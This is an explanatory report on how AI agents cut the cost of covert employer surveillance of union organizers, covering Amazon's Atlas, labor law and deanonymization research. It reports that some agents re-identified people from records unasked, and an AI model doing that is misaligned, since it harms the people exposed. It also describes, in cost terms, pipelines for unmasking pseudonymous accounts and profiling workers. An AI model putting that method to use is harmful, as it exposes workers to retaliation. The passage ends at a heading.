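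The first claim seems right about the scores. Every published score from the documents is for a building, and I know of no list that ranks named workers by union sympathy. A manager couldn't use a warehouse's score of 223 to decide whom to fire.

But the building's score comes from what individuals write and do. Atlas picks out common keywords so that managers can take a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion", in the words of the documents. If, for example, only a dozen of a site's 800 workers have used the keyword "union" on a board where posts carry names, managers could identify those dozen. The documents don't show that managers do this, but they do show that Amazon trains managers to find "informal leaders", workers who influence their colleagues, and to talk to them often in the hope that they will volunteer useful information, Sagan reports. So Amazon could use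 the model to decide where to look and rely on people to find out the rest.

Amazon's claim about helping workers also has some support. Its analysis found that the most common complaint in 60% of its North American regions was how process assistants, who help supervise other hourly workers, treated people. That finding would be useful to a company that wanted to treat its staff better, but also to one that wanted to keep a union out, and removing the grievances behind a union drive is among the less objectionable ways of doing so. The terms "labour union targets" and "threats" in the documents weaken Amazon's account, and a company that only wanted to know who needed more support would have little reason to track union cards.

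Garfield Hylton, who works at the Coventry warehouse, told Breese he had long known that Amazon logs every item he scans and every pause between scans. He had not known that it might also be using posts and staff surveys to estimate the risk of organizing. He knew about most of the data collection but not its purpose, which is enough to make the surveillance covert. If Amazon had told workers that their answers to the daily questions would be used in a labor risk score, the monitoring would have been disclosed, and many workers would presumably have answered differently or not at all.

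### Does it use general-purpose AI?

None of the published accounts of Amazon's system mentions a large language model or an agent that searches for information by itself. Fong writes that machine-learning models analyze and summarize the daily survey answers, and that a mathematical forecasting model assigns the scores. Rosenblum adds that AI finds phrases and keywords. Special-purpose software could do all of this. Amazon may have changed the system since 2024.

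Atlas is therefore little evidence on whether general-purpose AI makes surveillance cheap, but it does show demand. One of the world's largest employers built a system to find out where workers might organize, at a time when that took specialists and a lot of tidy data. A smaller company could not easily have copied it. If an ordinary AI agent can now read the same posts and write the same summary from a paragraph of instructions, employers without a data science department could do so too.

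The documents also show how labor law shapes what a large employer does. Amazon teaches managers the acronym TIPS for what they must not do during a union drive: threaten, interrogate, promise or spy. One slide warns managers who overhear workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's not to suddenly start eating there. This is sensible legal advice, since workers notice and report that kind of spying, but they are much less likely to notice software that counts keywords.

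### How common is monitoring?

Software that manages workers is very common, if we count every kind. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan.

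Workers report much less monitoring. In a 2023 survey commissioned by Britain's ICO, 19% of people said they believed an employer had monitored them.

These two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The OECD asked managers about a broad category that includes software for recording working hours, and it counted a firm as a user even if the software covered only a few of its staff. The ICO asked workers, who can only report monitoring they have noticed. Worker surveys therefore miss covert monitoring. Manager surveys don't separate it from uses like time clocks and shift planning, and a manager who monitored staff secretly would be unlikely to tell a pollster. Companies that sell monitoring software also publish surveys, often with striking numbers, but they benefit if employers think monitoring is already the norm.

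We have decent evidence that most large employers already own systems that could support covert surveillance, but almost no evidence about how many use them for that purpose.

### Why employers say they need it

Employers usually defend monitoring as a matter of security, safety or legal compliance, and in many cases they are right. A company needs records of who opened which file to trace the theft of a customer database. A delivery firm wants to know if a driver keeps braking hard.

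The law requires some employers to monitor their staff. American brokerage firms, for example, have to supervise employees' business communications and keep copies of them. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms around $3 billion, mostly because employees discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not archive. If a new law banned all employers from reading staff messages, brokerage firms could not comply with both that law and the existing rules.

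These reasons justify collecting the data much better than they justify secrecy about its use. A bank can tell its traders that it searches their messages for signs of market manipulation, and most banks do. The bank loses little by telling them, and may deter some manipulation. Secrecy is easier to defend when investigating a particular suspect, who might destroy the evidence. But the same archive serves both purposes, and a bank that has stored every message for the regulator can also search them for the word "union" in a few seconds.

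### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned some uses of AI at work since February 2, 2025. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use AI to sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to deduce whether they belong to a trade union. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

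The second ban would rarely apply, because it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as images of faces, and an employer looking for union members would probably read workers' messages instead if it could. The emotion ban has the same gap, because the act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, inferring mood from written text falls outside the ban. This rule therefore prohibits software that listens for anger in a worker's tone of voice, but not software that looks for anger in her comments on a feedback board.

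The act also classifies some uses as high-risk, including AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign someone competent to oversee the system. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

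The duty to inform workers would be a serious obstacle to covert surveillance, and the logs would help investigators afterwards. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to a system like Atlas. An employer could argue that a model that scores buildings does not monitor or evaluate any person, or that an ordinary office assistant is not a monitoring system. The second argument should fail if the employer has instructed the assistant to report on workers, but someone would first have to find that instruction.

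The EU's Platform Work Directive is narrower but deals with the problem more directly. It protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. They also may not collect data from workers' private conversations. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

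This is close to a ban on predicting union drives, and it applies whatever technology the platform uses. But the directive covers only personal data, so platforms will probably argue that scores for a whole city or depot are exempt. The ban also protects couriers but not warehouse employees like Hylton, even in the EU, which is an odd distinction. General data protection law does cover warehouse employees in the EU, and it treats trade union membership as especially sensitive.

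### State laws in the United States

No federal law requires private employers in general to tell workers that they are monitoring them. A few states do:

| State | What the employer must do | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of electronic monitoring it may use | $500, rising to $3,000 for repeated offenses |
| Delaware | Notify workers once in writing, or every day they use the system | $100 per violation |
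| New York | Give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it | $500, rising to $3,000 for repeated offenses |
| Maine | Tell workers before monitoring starts and in writing every year, and tell job applicants | $500 per violation |

Maine's law, which took effect in 2026, is the newest of these and goes furthest. It lets workers refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones, and it generally bars employers from using cameras or microphones to monitor them in their homes or private cars. These limits protect people who work from home more than another form to sign would.

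The notices are usually too general to tell employees how they are monitored. New York's law, for example, supplies wording that messages may be monitored "at any and all times and by any lawful means". A company can comply fully by giving this notice to every new employee and collecting signatures, without disclosing a hidden instruction in an AI assistant.

Connecticut also lets an employer skip the notice if it reasonably believes that employees are breaking the law or violating the employer's legal rights, and that monitoring may produce evidence. This exception is fair for real investigations, but it would not cover a search for union supporters, because organizing is legal.

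A notice law with better wording would still need larger penalties to deter employers. A company that expected a 10% chance of being caught each year, and a $500 fine if it was, would expect to lose $50 a year. If the fine applied separately to each of 5,000 workers, the expected loss would be $250,000 a year, which is more than some surveillance programs would save. How a court counts violations could therefore matter as much as the fine set by the statute.

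Legislators have tried to go further. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, which US senators introduced in 2023, would have made employers disclose their surveillance and barred them from using it to interfere with organizing, but it died without a vote. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required notice of automated systems used in employment decisions and stopped employers from relying on them alone to fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it was too broad.

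California employees still have some rights. Since 2023 they have been able to ask larger companies for the personal information those companies hold on them, much as Europeans can. From January 2027, state regulations also require companies to give notice before using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring or firing them. Producing a report that helps a manager decide whom to watch might not count as making such a decision.

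### Union contracts

A union can bargain for limits that legislators won't pass, and it has people on site who can check whether the company follows them. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS prohibits cameras that face the driver. UPS can still track its trucks, but under a rule the union obtained earlier, it generally cannot fire a driver solely because of GPS data unless the driver was dishonest. A driver who thinks UPS has broken this rule can file a grievance without first proving a manager's motive.

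Amazon's negotiations in Delta show how hard an employer may fight over this. The company wanted Unifor to accept in the contract that its current expectations for productivity, quality and "inactive time" were reasonable, and to let it change them to match its other warehouses in the province. Measuring inactive time depends on the kind of constant logging Hylton described in Coventry. The mediator wrote that under Amazon's terms, workers could complain only that the company had applied a policy inconsistently, and could not challenge the policy itself. According to the British Columbia Labour Relations Board, Amazon told him it would "never" move.

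Amazon replied that it runs these systems centrally, that keeping a different set for one building was impractical, and that Unifor had accepted a similar clause on attendance. But the mediator concluded that the productivity proposals had prevented real bargaining on some of the issues the union cared about most, and he recommended that an arbitrator settle the contract. Amazon wanted to keep negotiating, with the union free to strike and the company free to lock workers out. Rosenblum reports that the board ordered arbitration in August 2026.

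The arbitrator set the terms on November 13, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026). The contract covers 800 workers, raises pay to as much as $29 an hour by its end, improves severance pay, and gives long-serving employees an extra week of vacation. It runs for three years, according to Phan Nay's *BC Amazon Workers Get Ground-Breaking First Collective Agreement* (2026).

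Amazon workers on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022, and in April 2026 the US labor board ordered Amazon to bargain with them. By September, Fong writes, the company was still refusing. In British Columbia, by contrast, Amazon's violations of labor law led to a union certified without a vote and a contract the company could not block. Those consequences are far more serious than back pay, but the provincial labor board imposed them for Amazon's conduct toward the union, not for Atlas.

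Union contracts protect few American workers, since unions represent only about 7% of private-sector employees. They also do not protect the workers this kind of surveillance targets, who are still trying to form a union and have no contract yet. An employer that identifies these workers early enough may never have to sign one.

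## How much cheaper do AI agents make each step?

An employer looking for organizers has to search through a lot of ordinary conversation and writing, most of it about work. AI has made reading that material hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. The savings on other steps are smaller, but researchers have measured some of them carefully, especially for identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account.

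Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. They charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* list the same price for the two companies' strong models. A small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, costs one-eightieth as much. The table gives standard prices in late 2026 for a million tokens, roughly the length of the King James Bible.

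| Model | Reading a million tokens | Writing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The price of reading text with a small model has fallen by 90% in about five months. In June 2026, OpenAI priced the previous Luna model at $1 per million tokens read, according to an announcement quoted by Willison, who blogs about AI. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut this to 20 cents at the end of July, while under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. GPT-6 Luna costs half that, or 10 cents.

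### Transcribing speech

OpenAI estimates that live transcription costs $0.017 a minute, or about $1 an hour. If a typist needs four hours to transcribe an hour of speech and earns $25 an hour, the same transcript costs $100.

An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, which GPT-6 Luna can read for roughly a tenth of a cent. Transcribing that hour costs about 850 times as much, so an employer with a small budget would start with email and chat. To listen to conversations, it would also need a microphone in the room, except in video meetings, where the software often makes a transcript anyway.

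### Inferring traits from text

Research on what models can infer about a writer began with a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues. According to Lermen and colleagues, the study showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) repeats an example from this line of work. Someone complains online about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work and about what a shop now charges for "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne, although she mentions neither her age nor her city. Melbourne is known for hook turns, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* aired around 1990.

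If she had posted 10,000 words, reading them would cost about a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna and 11 cents with the strong models. Ford needed 50 investigators to learn similar things about its workers. But these studies tested traits such as income and location. They didn't test sympathy for a union, which researchers would have trouble verifying.

Even after models could infer traits, people still did some of the work of identifying the writer. In 2025 Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that extracted personal details from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. According to Lermen and colleagues, Du's team searched LinkedIn by hand to test whether those details identified anyone.

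### Finding the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues automated that search in February 2026. To measure how often it worked, they needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public bios. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing identifying names, usernames and web addresses but keeping details such as institutions and interests. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

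The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and abstained on almost all the others, so the names it gave were right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Dividing that by the success rate gives the cost of a correct identification:

> cost per correct identification = cost per attempt ÷ recall

This comes to between $1.50 and $6 per identification. A human investigator who spent three hours on each account at $50 an hour, and never failed, would cost $150 per identification, or 25 to 100 times as much.

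The agent used commercial web search, so the researchers could not tell how much of its success was due to the language model and how much to the search engine. They therefore built another system that works in four stages:

1. Extract: a model turns a person's posts into a short description of their work, interests and circumstances.
2. Search: software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
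3. Reason: a model compares those candidates with the person and chooses the best match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system rates its confidence in the match, and whoever runs it decides how high the rating must be before it gives a name.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%, or about one account. The researchers had adapted that method from an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone found 4.4%.

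The older method was designed for film ratings, which might be the only reason it did badly. So the researchers also tried matching people by the films they discussed in different Reddit communities, which is closer to the method's original purpose. At 99% precision, the older method identified nobody and the new system identified only 2.8% of people. The new system did much better with people who had written more. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

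### More candidates and harder cases

A larger pool of candidates makes the search harder, but not by much. At 90% precision, the four-stage system found 68.3% of the Hacker News accounts when the pool had 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when it had 89,000. Extending the trend, Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. At 99% precision, the system found 33% with the full pool in this test, compared with the 45.1% above, so the headline figure is only approximate.

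An employer often has few candidates to search. If it wants to know which of its 1,000 workers wrote an anonymous post about the company, it can start with the payroll. But the writer may not be on the payroll, whereas everyone in the Hacker News test had an account to find. The researchers examined this problem by splitting Reddit histories into an earlier and a later half. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of the existing matches by answering only when it was very confident, and 90% of the matches it proposed would be correct.

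The researchers warn that their test profiles are easier to identify than most real ones. People who link to LinkedIn from a forum account are not trying to hide, and they may also reveal more about themselves in their posts.

Attempts to identify people from interviews that Anthropic published give a better idea of the difference. In the interviews, 1,250 professionals described how they use AI at work, and Anthropic removed identifying details before releasing the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and believe they identified 9 of them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and found 43 people, or 3.4%, whose names kept coming up in repeated searches. Neither team had a list of real names to check against. At $1 to $4 per attempt, a success rate of 3.4% would mean paying $29 to $116 per person identified. This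 is still cheaper than three hours of an investigator's time, and an investigator would also fail to identify many of these people.

### Cheaper searches and open-weight models

Nobody could check the matches in the real interviews, so Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the five best identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the artificial interviews.

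Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An employer could run either on its own machines, where the developer cannot monitor the model's use. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, from what the models had learned in training.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, was among the five best at its highest reasoning setting. It read about 61,000 tokens per interview and wrote 1,700, which cost 14 cents at the prices Axios reported in July. Ten searches, the most it could make, would add 10 cents at OpenAI's rates. It succeeded 48% of the time, so a correct identification cost about 50 cents or less, compared with $1.50 to $6 in February. The comparison is inexact because the tasks were different and a success only required one of the model's suggested names to be right, but it suggests that the figure of $1 to $4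 per attempt is already out of date.

The models' success depended heavily on people's jobs. Averaged across all 15 combinations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's publications are easy to find and often unique, while many actors share the same credits. Wen and Li say their figures do not apply to the population as a whole. A warehouse worker with no website would presumably be much harder to find than a professor.

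Removing names did little to hide who was speaking. The researchers took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. A worker who describes an unusual job and a particular project in a staff survey may therefore be easy to recognize, even if the employer has removed all the names.

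### How little an agent needs

In March 2026, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues) tested how well agents do with very little information. The agent received a few of one Netflix user's film ratings, with some of the star counts and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that user's full record among the histories of 1,000 users.

| Ratings given | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
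|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the older method, but Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, and its results varied a lot between samples. With eight ratings, all three were nearly perfect. The general-purpose models could do this task from a description in ordinary language, but such models are not always more accurate than software written for one task.

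The researchers also tested an agent on real records without giving it a list of candidates. They selected 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent identified 10 of the people. It also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could confirm the name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people. The AOL histories were unusually informative and the ChatGPT sample was tiny, so neither rate is a good estimate for people in general.

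Agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one without names, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 25% or fewer. This could be a problem for laws that depend on an employer's purpose, because a manager might ask an agent only why morale is low on the night shift and receive the name of the person organizing the workers.

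### Writing a file on a named person

An employer often already knows a person's name and wants to learn more about them. Chen and colleagues built a system that starts with a name and a workplace, searches the web, and writes a file on the person. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and compared it with human experts.

| Who wrote the file | Facts per person | Share correct | Time |
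|---|---|---|---|
| The system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| The system with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| The system with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person, but it took twice as long as the ten minutes that the paper's summary gives for that price. At $50 an hour, the human expert's file would cost $15, about five times as much. The difference per correct fact is closer to thirtyfold, at about 3 cents for the Gemini version and $1 for the expert.

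Some of those facts add little. The largest categories were people's achievements and their accounts on other sites, and an employer could learn much of this from a résumé. The Gemini version also got about seven facts wrong per person, and a manager reading the file would not know which ones. Scientists have far more public information about them than most workers do.

The researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, using GPT-4.1. The system found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It combined the locations and dates of one person's social media posts to work out a weekly commute between two cities and where the family home was, and it estimated the person's wealth from restaurant visits. No single post contained any of this information. By contrast, a £3 check against the British construction blacklist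 could return only what someone had already written on a card.

### Reading 1,000 workers' messages for a month

Suppose an employer has a model read every email and chat message that its 1,000 workers write in a month. It already stores the messages, so obtaining them costs nothing extra. The rest of the calculation depends on some assumptions:

- Each worker writes 2,250 words on each of 20 working days. Together they write 45 million words a month, or 60 million tokens.
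- The model writes 5,000 tokens about each worker, including its reasoning, for a total of 5 million.
- It flags 20 workers, and a manager whose time costs $50 an hour spends an hour on each.
- A human investigator doing the same reading also costs $50 an hour and gets through 250 words a minute.

Reading then costs:

- GPT-6 Luna: 60 × $0.10 + 5 × $0.50 = $8.50
- GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2: 60 × $8 + 5 × $40 = $680
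- Human investigators: 3,000 hours × $50 = $150,000

| Who reads | Reading | Checking | Total | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $8.50 | $1,000 | $1,008.50 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $680 | $1,000 | $1,680 | $1.68 |
| Human investigators | $150,000 | $1,000 | $151,000 | $151 |

The employer would need about 19 full-time investigators to finish within the month. Compared with them, the strong models cut the cost of reading by a factor of 220, and the cheap model cuts it by a factor of more than 17,000. The total cost falls by less, a factor of 90 with the strong models and 150 with the cheap one, because the manager's time costs the same in every case.

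At the price Chrysler paid for John Andrews, an informer would cost about $4,700 a month in today's money. General Motors could afford roughly one for every 1,070 workers, so this employer might have had one. The cheap model, including the checking, costs about a fifth as much as one informer and covers everyone. Hiring operatives on Andrews's terms to read all the messages in eight-hour days would cost about $81,000.

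But Andrews heard things that workers would never have written on a company system, and a model that monitors the office chat has no access to a conversation in somebody's kitchen. Organizers who know the employer can read their messages will probably use their own phones, as the organizer in Flint used basements.

The number of words is a guess, but only a large error would change the result. If workers wrote five times as much, reading would cost $32.50 with the cheap model and $2,600 with the strong ones. The cost could also be lower, because OpenAI takes 40% off eligible work that can wait eight hours, and Anthropic has charged half price for work sent in batches.

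Transcribing calls would add a larger cost. If each worker spent 20 hours a month on calls averaging five participants, the employer would have 4,000 hours of audio a month, which would cost about $4,000 to transcribe. That is six times the cost of having the strong models read all the written messages.

With the cheap model, the manager's time makes up 99% of the total cost, so a careful employer might well choose a strong model instead. The strong model costs $671.50 more, the same as a little over 13 hours of checking. It would pay for itself if it wrongly flagged 14 fewer people.

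### What older software could already do

Employers could search messages for a keyword long before they had language models, and doing so cost even less than using GPT-6 Luna. If price alone mattered, AI would have changed very little for an employer that owned its workers' email.

A keyword search returns irrelevant messages and misses relevant ones. A search for "union" finds messages about the credit union, the European Union and Western Union, but misses a worker who writes, "See you at Rosa's on Thursday, and bring the cards." If a manager adds "cards" to the list, the search also returns messages about birthday cards. The search was cheap, but employers still had to pay people to read the results and make sense of them.

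A language model can use the rest of the conversation to judge which cards the worker meant. In Wen and Li's masking test, masking names reduced the average success rate on those 143 interviews only from 75% to 62%, because ordinary phrases about a person's role, project and dates were often enough to identify them. Models can also compare far more text at once than a person can keep in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's limit as just over a million tokens, enough for a month of messages from 17 of the workers in the example.

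Older tools also needed a separate keyword list for each language. On a site where people write to each other in Spanish, Polish and Tagalog, the employer would have needed someone who knew each language to write the lists and read the results. One general-purpose model can read all three, though models tend to do worse in languages with less training text. The identification experiments did not compare languages, so it is unclear how much accuracy an employer would lose.

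Employers also need fewer specialists than Amazon did to build Atlas. The older Netflix method needed an expert to decide, for example, how many days apart two dates could be and still count as a match. Ko and colleagues only told their agents in general terms what to compare. Reading every message in an office is a form of large-scale document analysis, which lower prices can make "economical to run broadly", according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

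Some of these experiments still needed specialists to get the best results. Researchers had to build the four-stage system and the one that wrote files on people. When Chen and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o with only web search and its usual reasoning, it found nine facts per person instead of 70. Newer models can do more on their own, so that gap has probably narrowed.

Older software is still good enough when the data is already in tables, as the eight film ratings were. For example, an employer does not need a language model to find out whose badge opened the side door at midnight.

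## What remains expensive, and do errors protect workers?

A cheap model can read a month of messages from 1,000 workers for less than $10, but only if the employer has the messages. Workers planning a union drive can talk somewhere else, and the employer may still need an informer to listen there. AI also doesn't reduce the penalties if the surveillance is discovered, and somebody still has to deal with the false alarms.

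### Getting into private conversations

US privacy law gives employers wide access to their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans intercepting other people's calls and messages, and its Stored Communications Act bans reading stored messages without authorization. But *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a paper for two advocacy groups, explains that an employer that runs the mail server can generally read what is on it. Consent also removes much of the protection, and some courts infer it when a worker who knows about a monitoring program makes a private call on a work phone.

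The law protects private conversations better. An employer may not record workers' conversations with a hidden tape recorder, and it must stop listening to a call on a business line once it realizes the call is personal. It normally may not access a worker's own password-protected account either.

| What the employer wants | How it could get it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work email, chat and badge records | It already has them | Almost nothing |
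| Public posts | Search for them | A little computing |
| Background data on a worker | Buy it from a data broker | The price, and often the worker's permission |
| A private group chat | Get somebody into the group | Finding and keeping an informer |
| A meeting in someone's home | Send an informer or plant a device | The informer's pay or the legal risk |

Many organizers know this and avoid company systems. One worker interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) said the company had a database of every keystroke and could look up who had typed "union". Organizers in the study used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or set up their own Slack and Discord groups.

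Employers sometimes get into workers' meetings anyway. During the pandemic, workers at a California hotel that housed people in quarantine met their union on Zoom to discuss safety. An organizer says in Capital & Main's *Inside the Secretive World of Union Busting* that managers joined the call and refused to identify themselves. The next day, the organizer says, management confronted a cleaner who had volunteered to speak for the group and pressed the worker to quit. The company later settled with the labor board and promised not to spy on the workers' Zoom meetings.

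AI makes informers more productive. John Andrews wrote a report every night, but an informer in a group chat can forward the conversation to a model and have it summarized for pennies. AI does much less to make informers easier to recruit. At the price Chrysler paid for Andrews, an informer in a chat with 200 members would cost about $23.50 per member per month, compared with about $1 per worker for reading and checking company messages.

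Employers still use informers. *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022) reports a survey of the lead organizers in 286 union elections held between 2016 and mid-2021. In 16% of the elections, the organizers said the employer had tried to infiltrate the organizing committee, compared with 28% in a similar survey covering 1999 to 2003. Employers may need informers less now, but the drop may also reflect unions' shift toward workplaces where employers resist them less.

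Employers can also get around the problem by buying data. Frerick and colleagues report that some brokers registered in California and Texas sell information on union activity, but they found no definitive link between these brokers and the consultants that employers hire to fight unions. If a broker's file counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the employer needs the worker's permission to buy it, which workers who need the job will usually give, and has to show the worker a copy before firing them because of it.

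The consultants remain expensive. An Iowa hospital spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on them during a recent union campaign. The lower amount would pay for a strong model to read the messages of 1,000 workers for about a year, and for a manager to check 20 of them each month. But consultants also try to change workers' minds, so a model that only identifies union supporters would replace only part of their work.

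### Keeping the secret with fewer people

Software lets an employer monitor workers with less help from people who might refuse. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike, the university first planned to have advisors and administrators report which students were striking. After protests, it made the students fill in an online form to get paid. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an advisor who sympathized with the strike might have "forgotten" to report a student, which the form prevented. Reiber took part in the organizing there, and the paper deliberately leaves out employers' side of the story. The form was not covert, but an employer that secretly asks 20 supervisors to report union talk also relies on people who could refuse or warn the workers.

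Supervisors and managers can also go to the union. A senior manager at Verizon Wireless contacted the Communications Workers of America because he "felt awful about the union-busting", a union official told Capital & Main. Verizon denies spying on union activity.

Software needs fewer people, but it leaves records that Andrews never did. The employer may have the system prompt, the access logs and the emails in which managers discussed what to look for. A software vendor may also hold copies that the employer cannot delete. Many of the key facts in the cases that Reiber and colleagues studied came from leaks or legal proceedings. An employer can keep its messages away from an outside AI company by running an open-weight model itself. But it would then probably need its own technical staff to set the model up, and they may find out what it is for.

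Logs help only workers who know enough to start a case. A worker who says she was fired for organizing has to show that she was organizing, that her employer knew, and that hostility to her organizing was part of the reason she was fired. The employer can then argue that it would have fired her anyway. Frerick and colleagues note that monitoring software makes this defense easier by recording small infractions that most workers commit at some point. A model could list all of one worker's late logins and long breaks for a few cents. AI may therefore make it easier for employers to hide the reason for a firing, even though it may also make the surveillance harder to hide.

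### What a firing costs

An employer that loses such a case pays the same whether it found the organizer with a model or a detective. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, calculates what it would cost a company with 500 workers to fire an organizer illegally, assuming that the labor board is certain to catch it:

- Six months' back pay: 26 weeks × 40 hours × $38.26 = $39,790
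- Hiring a replacement: $4,425
- Total: about $44,215

She compares this with an estimate that a union lowers a company's market value by about $60,000 per worker, or $30 million in this case. The firing would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a union by only 0.15 percentage points. Kleiner and Weil similarly concluded that penalties imposed between 2000 and 2009 were too modest to make employers comply promptly.

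The $30 million is much less certain than the $44,215. Studies that compare narrow union wins with narrow losses have found no effect on share prices, although companies with close elections may not be typical. If unions cost shareholders little, employers have much less financial reason to break the law. The calculation also leaves out strikes, bad publicity and orders to bargain with the union. Even if a union would cost the company only $2 million, the firing would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a union by 2.2 percentage points.

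### The false-alarm problem

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 workers are organizing. A model reads everyone's messages and flags 90% of the organizers and 5% of everyone else. That is 18 organizers and 49 other workers, so 27% of the people it flags are organizers. These rates are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published error rates for finding organizers in workplace messages.

The general formula is:

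> precision = (recall × share organizing) ÷ (recall × share organizing + false-flag rate × share not organizing)

Precision depends heavily on how many people are organizing, even with the same model. The table assumes that a manager whose time costs $50 an hour spends an hour on each person the model flags.

| Organizers among 1,000 workers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Cost of checking | Cost per organizer flagged |
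|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% | $2,585 | $1,436 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | $3,350 | $186 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | $6,750 | $75 |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% | $15,250 | $56 |

The model is least accurate at the start of a union drive, when only a couple of people are involved and an employer could most easily stop it. By the time 300 workers are involved, its list of those workers is mostly right. But a union can already petition for an election with support from 30% of the workers, so the employer will probably hear about the drive without a model.

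Even if each of the 67 checks took ten hours, they would cost $33,500 in total, far less than the $150,000 a month for human readers.

The manager will also make mistakes. If he correctly confirms 80% of the real organizers and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, he ends up with about 14 organizers and five innocent people. A quarter of the names on the final list would still be wrong, and he would have missed more organizers than the model did.

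The employer could also use a strong model to check the flags. Rereading all the messages of the 67 flagged workers would cost about $46 at the prices used earlier. If the model kept 90% of the organizers flagged and cleared 80% of the others, precision would rise from 27% to 62%. The real improvement might be smaller, because both models could misunderstand the same joke. Cheap AI reading therefore makes checking cheaper too, unless the employer requires a person to review every case.

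### Why an unreliable list can still be useful

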